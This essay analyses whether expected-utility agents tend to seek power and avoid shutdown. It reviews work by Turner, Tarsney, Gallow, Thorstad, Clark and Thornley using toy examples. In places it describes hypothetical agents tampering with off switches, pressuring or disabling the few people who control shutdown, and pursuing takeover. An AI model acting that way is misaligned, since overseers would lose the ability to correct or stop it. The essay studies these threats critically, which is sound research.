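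A tool that improves the agent's chances no matter which outcome it wants would satisfy the stricter condition. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Without the tool, the agent can give any one of them a probability of 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. With it, the agent can raise its chosen outcome to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. If the outcomes have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the tool raises expected utility from 0.625 to 0.85. It would also raise expected utility for any other set of utilities, unless they were all equal.

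Agents would also take risks to gain power of this kind. Tarsney points out that any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would accept some small chance of an outcome it dislikes to reach a position that is better in the sense of interiority. In the example above, the agent would accept up to about a 26% chance of its worst outcome to get the tool.

Free information gives an agent at least as much power as going without it, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney links this to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximiser. Money, energy and computing power would satisfy the interiority condition if we idealise them as helping with any goal. In practice, gaining one kind of power usually means giving up some other possibility, so Tarsney accepts that real choices will rarely if ever meet either condition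 exactly.

Tarsney therefore tries a looser comparison that allows outcomes to be relabelled, much as Turner and colleagues do. The large room then counts as more powerful than the small one. But Proposition 3 shows that inclusion after relabelling guarantees only weak convergence, so agents might split evenly. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second lottery only moves more probability from A to B. Anyone who prefers A to B still goes up, and anyone who prefers B to A would have gone down anyway, so the extra lottery leads no one else to go down. Proposition 4 restores strict convergence if the relabelled lotteries lie strictly inside the larger range.

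### Why power can't always rank the options

Proposition 5 shows that no ranking of all possible positions by power could reliably predict which position agents are more likely to choose. Suppose there are six outcomes and an agent can have one of two abilities. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, after which the other five are equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/8, leaving 1/8 for each of the others.

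An agent that is easy to please might give one outcome a utility of 0 and the other five a utility of 1. The veto guarantees it a utility of 1, while the boost gives it an expected utility of 7/8. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. Its expected utility is 3/8 with the boost and 1/5 with the veto. A population could be made up almost entirely of either sort of agent without favouring any particular outcome. Most agents would choose the veto if the population were mostly easy to please, and the boost if it were mostly hard to please.

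A more specific assumption about goals gives a definite answer. If the six utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, about 71% of agents choose the boost. But this figure depends on the distribution of utilities as well as on the two abilities. Tarsney concludes that any general definition of power must either leave some options unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

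This matters less as agents approach absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can use it as a perfect veto or a perfect boost, so no expected utility maximiser could be in a better position. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries cause only small changes in expected utility. An agent with a good chance of gaining such power might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it, unless the agent already expected to do very well without it.

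Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power there is risky and may rule out other things an agent wants, such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence may then be of little use for predicting what the agent will do.

The agent in the three-door example starts with absolute power over the six outcomes, since it can bring about any of them with certainty. Every door takes away some of that power, and door three takes away the least. The example therefore covers only one part of acquiring resources, which is keeping options open. It leaves out what an agent must usually do to gain new options.

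### What delay does to the majority

We can put the large room at a disadvantage by making it take one extra step to reach. Suppose that the six utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the agent gets nothing while it waits. The delay then multiplies the value of every outcome in the large room by γ and leaves the small room's outcomes unchanged.

For any x between 0 and 1, the chance that both outcomes in the small room have utilities below x is x². If M is the highest of the three utilities in the large room, the delay makes that room worth γM, so it is worth more than the small room with probability γ²M². The average of M² is 3/5, so the large room is better for a share 0.6γ² of goals.

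This share falls below one half when γ is under about 0.913. Longer delays can also bring it below one half for more patient agents. With k extra steps the share is 0.6γ²ᵏ, so if γ is 0.99, it stays above one half with nine extra steps but not with ten.

The case for avoiding shutdown holds up better, because the small room is still just as quick to reach. With one extra step, the large room is the best of all three doors for a share of 0.5γ³. The remaining goals divide equally among outcomes 1, 2 and 3, so shutdown is best for (1 − 0.5γ³)/3 of goals:

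| Discount factor γ | Goals that favour the large room over the small room | Goals for which shutdown is the best of the three doors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 54% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 31% |

Shutdown is the best choice for at most a third of goals, however impatient the agent is. Delay can therefore reverse the prediction about gathering resources without reversing the one about self-preservation.

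The exact threshold depends on the utility of the extra step. If it were 1/2 instead of 0, the majority would last until γ fell below about 0.77. Turner's blog post has a similar example in which an agent can have candy now, or wait one step and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. Waiting has its own random reward, so an agent that cares only about the next step chooses to wait for half of all goals. That share rises to 2/3 as the agent cares more about the future, so impatience weakens the majority in this example but doesn't reverse it.

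When the larger set of options includes the smaller one, even a tiny delay in reaching the larger set lowers the share of agents that choose it. In the version where door three leads to all five outcomes, 4/5 of agents choose it if it takes no extra step. If it does take an extra step, agents whose favourite is outcome 2 or 3 are no longer indifferent and take door two. The share choosing door three is again 0.6γ², which is just under 3/5 when agents are very patient.

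### Effort and opposition

Effort has a similar effect to delay. Suppose both rooms are equally quick to reach, but entering the large one lowers the agent's utility by 0.07, only 7% of the range between the worst and best possible utilities. Each room is then better for about half of goals. With any larger reduction, the small room is better for most goals.

When resources are contested, an agent that tries to gather them may fail. Suppose guards may shut the agent down when it tries to enter the large room. Agents that prefer the large room are no longer a majority once the chance of shutdown exceeds about 25%. This threshold would be lower for agents that especially dislike being shut down, since the calculation is based on the assumption that shutdown is no worse on average than any other single outcome.

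Resources that an agent can get without giving anything up therefore help with almost any goal, or at worst make no difference. Resources that require sacrifices, take time or must be competed for help only with goals that gain enough from the extra options to make up for those drawbacks. This makes expected utility theory a weaker basis for predicting resource acquisition than for predicting self-preservation.

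Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, argues that we should compare an agent's best plan for seeking power with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how likely the plan is to succeed, how long it would take, what the agent would gain, what it would have to do along the way and how bad failure would be. An employee might want to steal $10 million from her company but decide against it because she likes her job, objects to stealing or fears getting caught. An AI system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computing power but might not have time to hack into other computers to get it.

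In an earlier version of this argument, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith observed that the classic case for AI takeover assumes a system that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system would give up almost nothing by taking power, so even a slight benefit could make it worthwhile. If takeover is difficult or the system has only a few ways to attempt it, its incentives are much less clear.

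## How much of the result comes from assumptions about goals?

Delay, effort and opposition affect what an agent gives up by seeking power, but what it gains depends on its goals. The calculations so far have assumed that utility attaches to final outcomes and that every rearrangement of the utilities counts equally. Neither assumption about goals is part of expected utility theory, and without them the majorities in favour of power-seeking can shrink or disappear.

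### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and one of Turner's co-authors, has argued that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. One example is a robot that only twitches. A utility function can be defined over histories, which are complete records of what the robot has observed and done. If the function awards 1 for every step at which the robot makes the twitch its program specifies, and 0 for any other movement, the robot gets the highest possible score and counts as a perfect expected utility maximiser. The same method works for any other program. If histories can end early, the function must also award nothing after the first departure from the program, or the robot could gain by departing from it once to avoid an ending.

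Omohundro's driver, who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago, is no longer irrational on this view, because the driver may value going round in circles. The trip wastes fuel only if the driver cares about where it ends.

To predict an agent's behaviour, we therefore also need a premise about what it cares about. The twitching robot does nothing to protect its future twitching. A robot that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would behave identically until something threatened it, but would then protect itself, because breaking down would lower its total.

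Katja Grace disagrees with Shah about how much this matters. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) calls an agent goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that the reasons to be consistent do push agents toward being goal-directed. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about some outcomes, since fuel wasted on circular trips can't help bring them about, but it gives the twitching robot no reason to change.

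Training could give systems goals about outcomes, which expected utility theory alone does not imply. Developers often reward systems for results, such as winning a game or passing a test, and this tends to remove wasteful behaviour that lowers the score. That is a good reason to expect many trained systems to have such goals.

### What the utilities attach to

We can extend the three-door example to see how much this premise matters. Suppose an agent in either room spends three steps there and chooses one of the room's outcomes at each step. An agent behind door one stays shut down for all three steps.

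If only the last outcome has utility, the count is the same as before. But suppose the agent has a separate utility for each sequence of observations. Door one still leads to one sequence, but the small room now allows 2³ = 8 and the large room 3³ = 27.

Now suppose utility can also depend on the agent's actions, and the agent has three buttons in every state. In the large room, each button leads to a different outcome. In the small room, two of the buttons do the same thing. After shutdown, no button has any effect, which is how a Markov decision process usually represents a terminal state. If the history records which buttons the agent pressed, there are 27 histories behind every door.

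With distinct utilities, each history is the favourite in an equal share of rearrangements. The share of goals that favour each door is therefore its share of the histories:

| What has utility | Shutdown | Small room | Large room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last outcome | 1 of 6 (17%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| The sequence of observations | 1 of 36 (3%) | 8 of 36 (22%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Observations and actions, with buttons still available after shutdown | 27 of 81 (33%) | 27 of 81 (33%) | 27 of 81 (33%) |
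| Observations and actions, with no buttons after shutdown | 1 of 55 (2%) | 27 of 55 (49%) | 27 of 55 (49%) |

The contrast grows with more steps. With ten steps, shutdown is best for only about one in 60,000 goals over observations alone, but still for a third of goals over observations and actions if the buttons remain available. After the NeurIPS paper, Turner reached the same general conclusion, that instrumental convergence is strong for goals about observations alone and vanishes for unrestricted goals about observations and actions.

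In the last row, only one of the two forms of power-seeking appears. If a shut-down agent can't act at all, nearly every goal favours staying in operation, but the large room loses its advantage. Its extra outcomes no longer matter because pressing a redundant button also produces a different history.

The majority depends on which differences goals may depend on, as well as on the environment. Anyone can add a log of past actions to an environment's states without changing what the agent can physically do. If goals may depend on the log, the majority disappears. Nobody would build an agent that cares which dead buttons it presses while switched off, but excluding such goals for that reason relies on knowledge about which goals people build into agents.

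### Giving every goal equal weight

Even if only final outcomes matter, the result depends on how Turner and colleagues weight rearrangements of goals. They weight them all equally, including ones people may be unlikely to specify.

The more goals there are that avoid shutdown for each one that favours it, the likelier designers must be to produce each shutdown-favouring goal for the result to reverse. In the three-door example, the ratio is five to one. If designers were w times as likely to produce each goal that favours shutdown as each goal that avoids it, the chance of getting a shutdown-favouring goal would be w/(w + 5). This reaches one half when w is 5 and 90% when w is 45. For goals about three steps of observations, the ratio is 35 to one, so w would have to exceed 35 to reverse the result.

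Realistic goals also have more structure than an arbitrary list of utilities. A Pac-Man agent gets points for eating dots, and a football agent gets points for scoring. Most rearrangements of these rewards would follow no simple rule and would give very different values to positions that look almost the same. Turner later called it unrealistic to assume that every rearrangement is a goal people might specify.

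Assuming more structure in the goals can weaken or strengthen the result. Suppose outcome 1 in the three-door example is grey, outcomes 2 and 4 are red, and outcomes 3, 5 and 6 are blue. If goals can only rank colours, shutdown is best for 1/3 of them, up from 1/6. An agent with any of the other goals can do equally well in either room, because both contain red and blue outcomes. But if the agents we build all want as many coins as possible and the large room has the most coins, they will all go there.

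### Random desires and even odds

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires would be random, and asks what such an agent would do. He assigns each possible world a number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. He assumes that we have the same expectation for every world's number, that our probabilities are symmetric around that expectation, and that learning one world's number gives us no information about the others.

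In a one-off decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, even if one would destroy it and the other would make it rich.

This seems to contradict the three-door example, in which either room is better than shutdown for most goals. The results differ because an agent in that example chooses again after entering a room. Suppose instead that chance picks the outcome, with equal probabilities, and that the agent's utilities are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and spread. An agent is then equally likely to prefer either door in any pair. But shutdown is the best of all three doors for 37.5% of agents, compared with 32% for the small room and 30% for the large one.

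Shutdown comes first because of what Gallow identifies as a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of a room is an average over several outcomes, so it is rarely very high or very low. Door one leads to a single outcome, so it has the best chance of being either the best door or the worst. Gallow doubts that this bias favours self-improvement or new technology, because their results are often hard to predict.

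He finds two other biases. Agents tend to keep their current desires, because their future selves will then make choices they approve of. In his simplest example, an agent that keeps its desires can later choose between a and b, while an agent that changes them will certainly choose a, so the agent compares the better of two worlds with a single world. If all the worlds have the same distribution of values, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

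Agents also tend to favour acts that leave them more choices later. Suppose an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes whose values are independent and identically distributed, only one agent in ten takes the first. This agrees with the counting result for the three doors.

But wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can stay safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Since playing can lead to many further choices, an agent with random desires is likely to play. This difference doesn't show up in the three-door example, because the doors that keep the agent running also offer more choices.

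The biases Gallow identifies also don't make any particular act likely. Someone choosing a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either. Gallow concludes that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

The assumption that an agent's desires for different worlds are independent is easy to criticize, because we would expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. In reply to critics of a draft, Gallow asked which other probability distribution he should use, and said he had chosen the most natural one to be charitable to the thesis. His question is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that we should expect power-seeking even when we don't know an agent's goals. It is less of a problem for someone with evidence about which goals training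 produces, because they don't need a neutral distribution.

Gallow also argues that the outcome of a real decision includes the choice itself. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike taking time off to seize resources, even if doing so would help it later. One reply is that a superintelligence could gather resources with only minor downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't assume the downsides are minor without assuming something about its desires. He is right about downsides in general, but lost time and the risk of failure matter to many different goals, and greater ability would reduce both.

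Another reply avoids using a distribution over goals. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and expects that human intervention will not improve the goal or correct the agent's mistakes. If the goal takes time to achieve, any chance that people will stop the agent early lowers how much of the goal it can expect to achieve. This is true of each such goal separately, so the argument does not depend on how common such goals are. Clark excludes goals that depend on the continued existence and welfare of the people who can intervene.

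Clark's argument is the best answer to Gallow's even odds, but it considers only goals that need the agent to keep running, whereas Gallow's random desires include many that an early shutdown would satisfy. Clark concedes that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict that an agent will act on that incentive.

### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

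Thorstad's objection concerns how far an agent would go in pursuing its goals. Most people want some power, but hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Thorstad argues that those who fear AI will permanently disempower humanity must show that many intelligent agents would probably pursue some value far enough to cause this, a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

He argues that results about shutdown suggest that an agent already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, which matters if we were counting on the off switch to stop it. But the results don't show that an agent would try to disempower anyone in the first place. It could use its options to save whales or help people.

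Thorstad also argues that the threat would be easy to remove if the counting argument worked. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, each representing a harmless activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland offered 95 outcomes in the three-door example and the rooms still offered five, it would be the best choice for 95% of goals. Defenders of the theorem could accept that this removes the threat. They could instead object that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as much the same, but then they could no longer rely on counting states.

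The second answer is more convincing. Most goals that developers would give an agent concern the world outside Dreamland, which an agent in Dreamland can't affect. A system that preferred counting sheep to its work would be useless, so developers would try to train the preference away. But Thorstad is right that this answer replaces the count with an assumption about what agents care about.

His most general objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her, valuing helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added as options, most rearrangements would give a crime the highest value, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

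This also undermines the calculation of how likely designers must be to produce goals that favour shutdown, which depends on each goal's relative weight staying the same as the list of outcomes grows. If moral training rules out robbery and murder together, adding more crimes to the list doesn't make the designer's task harder.

The strength of the objection depends on how reliably training shapes values. Thorstad criticises the theorems for assuming almost nothing about designers, when we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving moral reasons. He offers this as evidence that systems can recognise a badly specified goal. The refusal is evidence of moral understanding, but a system could understand moral reasons in conversation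 without acting on them.

Clark's argument applies even to an agent that cares about everyone's welfare. Such an agent has reason not to kill people, but it may still have reason to stop them from overriding it. It could make itself indispensable, or influence the few people who control the off switch. Suppose 1,000 people out of 8 billion control it and everyone's welfare counts equally. Even if the agent reduced the welfare of those 1,000 to zero, total welfare would fall by only one part in eight million. If the agent expected human intervention to do more damage than that, it would have a reason to prevent the intervention.

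This shows how loss of human control could follow from a less extreme goal than the ones Thorstad discusses. It doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the agent must still judge that the attempt is worth the risk. An agent that valued people's authority as well as their welfare, or expected to learn from their corrections, would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

### Turner's later reservations

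Turner's criticisms of his own work overlap with Thorstad's. He came to think that the focus on optimal policies distracted from alignment research, and that the NeurIPS paper strongly encouraged readers to mistake reward for a trained system's goal. He delayed publicising his 2022 paper with Tadepalli partly because he thought that common worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided and that sharing the result would make matters worse.

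He still thinks we can learn something from the theorems about systems that plan using an internal utility function defined over the system's own picture of the world. He also considers the 2022 paper more relevant to realistic agents, because its results don't require optimal behaviour.

### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

All these arguments assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires completeness. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes building agents with incomplete preferences, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown.

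Under his proposal, an agent has preferences only between histories with the same length of time until shutdown. A factory agent would prefer making 11 paperclips in one hour to making 10 in one hour, but it would have no preference between any one-hour history and any two-hour history. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that was indifferent between 10 paperclips in one hour and 20 in two would prefer 11 in one hour to 20 in two, while an agent that lacked a preference would still lack one after a small bonus was added to either history.

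An agent usually doesn't know when it will shut down, so it also needs a way to compare uncertain plans. One rule is to compare them separately for each possible shutdown time. If one plan is at least as good as another for every time and better for some, the agent prefers it. Suppose our factory agent could spend some effort on making its off switch less likely to work:

| Plan | Chance of shutdown after one hour | Paperclips if it runs for one hour | Paperclips if it runs for two hours | Expected paperclips |
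|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50% | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Tamper with the switch | 10% | 9 | 19 | 18 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips tampers with the switch. Thornley's agent leaves it alone, because tampering would leave it with one fewer paperclip at every length. It still has a reason to work well, since it prefers more paperclips for any given length. Clark notes that such an agent falls outside the argument about human intervention, because no single utility scale can represent its preferences.

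In the three-door example, such an agent has no preference between shutdown and any outcome in the rooms, so it needs some further rule, such as choosing at random, to decide whether to take door one. But it can still compare the five outcomes in the rooms, since it keeps running in all of them, and the large room is better than the small one for 3/5 of goals. Thornley's proposal therefore removes the preference for self-preservation but not the one for resources.

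The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that others can exploit an agent that has them. Suppose the agent has a guaranteed one-hour history with 11 paperclips. Someone offers to swap it for a two-hour history with 20, and the agent accepts because it has no preference between the two. They then offer a one-hour history with 10 paperclips, and it accepts again. The agent has now traded 11 paperclips in one hour for 10, which is worse by its own standards.

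Thornley answers that incomplete preferences permit these swaps but don't require them. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post he co-wrote, calls a strategy dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The post argues that no theorem shows agents must either maximise expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. The results people cite for this, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, prove other things. An agent can avoid the loss in the example by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

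Critics reply that a rule like this may gradually recreate the missing preferences. Suppose the factory agent has turned down the one-hour history with 11 paperclips for the two-hour history with 20. It must now either accept a one-hour history with 10 or give up one paperclip to keep running, which leaves it with 19 in two hours. The rule forbids the first option, so the agent gives up a paperclip to avoid shutdown.

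This problem arises only because the agent earlier turned down a better one-hour history. If people always decide when the agent shuts down and never offer it such a choice, the rule gives it no reason to pay. The objection is more serious for agents that make many decisions affecting how long they run. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore avoid exploitation, but the rule that prevents it can restore some resistance to shutdown.

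The agent's remaining preference for resources could still lead it to disable its off switch as a side effect, even though it has no preference about when it shuts down. Suppose that taking over the factory's power supply would let the agent make 12 paperclips in one hour or 24 in two, but would also disconnect the switch. The agent would prefer this plan because it produces more paperclips than leaving the switch alone, whether the agent runs for one hour or two.

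## Do satisficers seek power less than maximisers?

Thornley's agent still tries to make as many paperclips as it can in whatever time it has. A satisficer tries only to make enough. Whether this makes it more likely to leave its off switch alone depends on how it chooses among options that are good enough. Herbert Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, while Turner's picks at random among all of them. In the three-door example, Turner's version avoids shutdown exactly as often as a maximiser does. Simon's may shut down far more often, or never, depending on where it looks first.

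### Stopping at the first acceptable option

Simon's basic procedure didn't specify which acceptable option an agent would choose. Simon noted that people often examine options one at a time, so he proposed treating the first satisfactory one they find as their choice. For example, a chess player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without checking whether another move also mates. Simon conceded that this makes the move hard to predict, because there is no theory of the order in which players examine their options. The house seller's choice is easier to predict because the buyers arrive in a definite order.

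Stopping early saves effort because the agent doesn't have to compare the acceptable options or even find most of them. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than 60 years of research on the idea and concluded that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the agent knows the probabilities, but can be highly effective when the agent doesn't.

An agent that finds nothing acceptable can lower its aspiration level or look for options it hadn't considered. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with odds nobody could calculate. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options listed, and tried to invent safer ones.

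### Choosing at random among acceptable plans

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) defines a satisficer differently. Its agent calculates the expected utility of every plan, keeps the plans that reach a threshold, and picks one of those uniformly at random. If no plan reaches the threshold, the definition gives every plan a probability of zero, so it doesn't specify what the agent would do. This satisficer saves no effort, because it evaluates every plan before choosing, but its behaviour is easier to analyse.

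They illustrate it with a simplified Pac-Man game that has three final outcomes. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it, but if it goes right, it can end the game with either an apple or a cherry. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The table gives the probability that each kind of agent dies. A minimiser picks the outcome with the lowest utility. A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility, so it usually picks the best outcome but sometimes a worse one.

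| Utilities of apple, cherry, ghost | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer with a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 1/2 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 1/2 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 1/2 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

On average, every kind of agent dies a third of the time, but the agents differ in how many of the six assignments lead them to favour the fruit. The maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann chooser each favour the fruit under four assignments and the ghost under two. The satisficer favours the fruit under two, is evenly split under the other four, and never favours the ghost. In the caption to their version of this comparison, Turner and Tadepalli give the share of assignments favouring the fruit as two-thirds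 for all four agents, but for the satisficer it is one third.

### Retargetability

The swap argument for maximisers turned each goal that favoured shutdown into several that didn't. Turner and Tadepalli realised that this requires only a setting that can be changed to redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another, so the agent doesn't have to choose the best outcome. They call a decision rule with such a setting retargetable.

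The setting can be something other than a utility function. In one example, it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 for any of the other five numbers changes the outcome from death to survival, so five settings lead to survival and one leads to death. A player that walks into the ghost at every setting is not retargetable.

Theorem 3.6 generalises this. It compares two sets of outcomes, A and B, and says that a setting favours A if it makes the agent more likely to end up in A than in B. Suppose there are n ways of rearranging the settings that meet three conditions:

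- Each rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
- The result is always a setting that the agent could have.
- Different rearrangements never produce the same result, even when they start from different settings.

Then in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. The proof uses the same count as the swap argument.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Turner and Tadepalli construct a function that favours the ghost under three of the six ways to assign the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the outcomes. Swapping the ghost's number with that of either fruit always reverses the preference. Applying both swaps to each of the three assignments that favour the ghost produces only three different assignments, each of them twice, so the result is a tie at three each rather than the two-to-one majority for the fruit that we might expect.

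Turner's satisficer meets the theorem's conditions for two reasons. Its choices don't depend on how outcomes are labelled, so swapping two outcomes' utilities also swaps the probabilities that it chooses them. It is also at least as likely to choose an outcome from a set as from any subset of that set.

Suppose a satisficer in the three-door example is more likely to shut down than to enter the large room. If shutdown and outcome 4 swap utilities, they also swap probabilities. The large room contains outcome 4, so its probability is now at least shutdown's old probability. Shutdown now has outcome 4's old probability, which was no higher than the large room's old probability. The agent therefore becomes more likely to enter the large room than to shut down. Swapping shutdown with outcome 5 or 6 has the same effect, so n is 3.

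### Turner's satisficer and the three doors

Suppose the six outcomes have distinct utilities and k of them reach the threshold. Shutdown is acceptable in k/6 of the 720 ways to assign the utilities to the outcomes, and when it is acceptable, the satisficer chooses it with probability 1/k. The agent therefore shuts down a sixth of the time wherever we set the threshold, as long as at least one outcome reaches it. It enters the small room a third of the time and the large room half of the time.

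These are exactly the maximiser's shares. Any rule that ignores the outcomes' labels and always chooses something gives the same shares. Across all 720 assignments, each outcome is equally often the best, the second best and so on, so each has the same average probability of being chosen.

The averages hide a difference between individual agents. A maximiser with a given goal either always shuts down or never does. If all six outcomes are acceptable, every satisficer shuts down with probability 1/6. Suppose agents that are still running go back to the start each morning and choose again, treating each day as a separate problem. After ten days, five-sixths of the maximisers are still running, but only about 16% of the satisficers are, because each satisficer has a new 1/6 chance of shutting down every day it runs.

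Counting the assignments that favour each option also hides that satisficers and maximisers shut down equally often. If four outcomes are acceptable, a satisficer's chance of shutting down is never above 1/4, so every assignment favours staying on. For maximisers, one in six assignments favours shutdown. The count alone would therefore make satisficers seem more averse to shutdown than maximisers.

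### Agents that choose at random

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. This covers maximisers, minimisers, Boltzmann choosers, satisficers, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options.

The theorem even covers an agent that ignores its utility function and picks a final outcome at random. In the three-door example, this agent has the same 1/6 chance of shutting down, although it has no preference for staying on. The theorem is therefore as much about sets of options as about agency. Maximisers, minimisers and random choosers give the same result because they all choose from the same list of outcomes, so the shared result is weak evidence that agency itself leads to power-seeking.

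Thorstad expects many of his criticisms of the earlier theorems to apply to their extensions too. He thinks that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about its motives. The random chooser supports this view, because the theorem holds for it even though its values don't affect its choice.

An agent that picks an outcome at random still needs the ability to bring it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that opens one of the three doors at random shuts down a third of the time, and is no more likely to enter the large room than the small one.

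A satisficer that judges whole doors falls in between. Suppose it accepts any door with at least one acceptable outcome behind it, then picks one of those doors at random. With four acceptable outcomes, it shuts down about 23% of the time, enters the small room 37% of the time and the large room 40%. Turner's satisficer therefore matches the maximiser only if it chooses between complete plans.

### Montezuma's Revenge

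Turner and Tadepalli also apply retargetability to training. They treat the whole training process as a decision rule whose setting is the reward function and whose result is the trained agent's behaviour. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They give a semi-formal argument about what different algorithms would learn, not an experiment.

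The player begins with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If the reward depends only on the first action, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other actions as favour going down. This is true both of an agent that takes the action with the highest reward and of a simple learner that estimates the rewards by trying the actions repeatedly.

Now suppose the player will die unless it goes down. If the reward depends on where the player ends up, most reward functions favour going down, because only a living player can reach most of the outcomes. This reverses the prediction made when the reward depends on the player's actions. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

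The paper then considers rewards for what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, so an agent that could reach any of them would leave under most reward functions.

Changing the rewards can redirect an agent only if its learning algorithm explores well enough to find the alternatives. Suppose a game's final reward is a fixed amount for each item the player holds. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the items are worth. A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it trained an agent that stayed in the first room for a key there, the key must have been worth more than the sword, and swapping their values would make the agent leave to get the sword. This example works only for an imperfect agent. The player could hold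 both items, so an agent that always found the best result would leave in either case.

Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that solved the game, explores much more widely, so Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even easier to retarget. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will produce agents that seek power under most reward functions. They think agents trained with 2022 methods posed no such danger because they couldn't learn the complex sequences of actions needed to stop their designers from switching them off.

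The paper doesn't prove that people will build such systems. Its theorem is no reason to worry about an agent whose aims match human interests, and it doesn't apply to an agent that can't be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli also didn't see how to apply it to some environments, such as those with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe.

In an essay that the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2024) released as a recording, Turner later argued that we can't predict what training will produce by counting the functions it could produce. One of his examples was a neural network trained on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 problems get most of the others wrong, but the network learned to solve problems it hadn't seen. Turner listed his own two papers on power-seeking among the counting arguments he considered irrelevant.

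The addition example shows that training can strongly favour some functions over others that fit the same data. Theorem 3.6 still holds, but it applies to a training process only if rearranging the rewards redirects the trained agent as the theorem requires. Researchers can test this by swapping rewards in a simulated environment and retraining the agent.

### When the search order decides

Simon's satisficer may not be retargetable even if it can reach every outcome. Suppose it examines the six outcomes in order, starting with shutdown, and takes the first acceptable one. It then shuts down whenever shutdown is acceptable. If k outcomes are acceptable, this happens in k/6 of assignments. With four acceptable outcomes, it shuts down in two-thirds of assignments (480 of 720).

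In the remaining third of cases, where shutdown is unacceptable, the satisficer always enters the small room. Only one of the other five outcomes can also be unacceptable, so at least one of the two outcomes in the small room must be acceptable, and the agent stops there without looking in the large room. This satisficer never gathers resources, although half of all maximisers with the same utilities would choose the large room.

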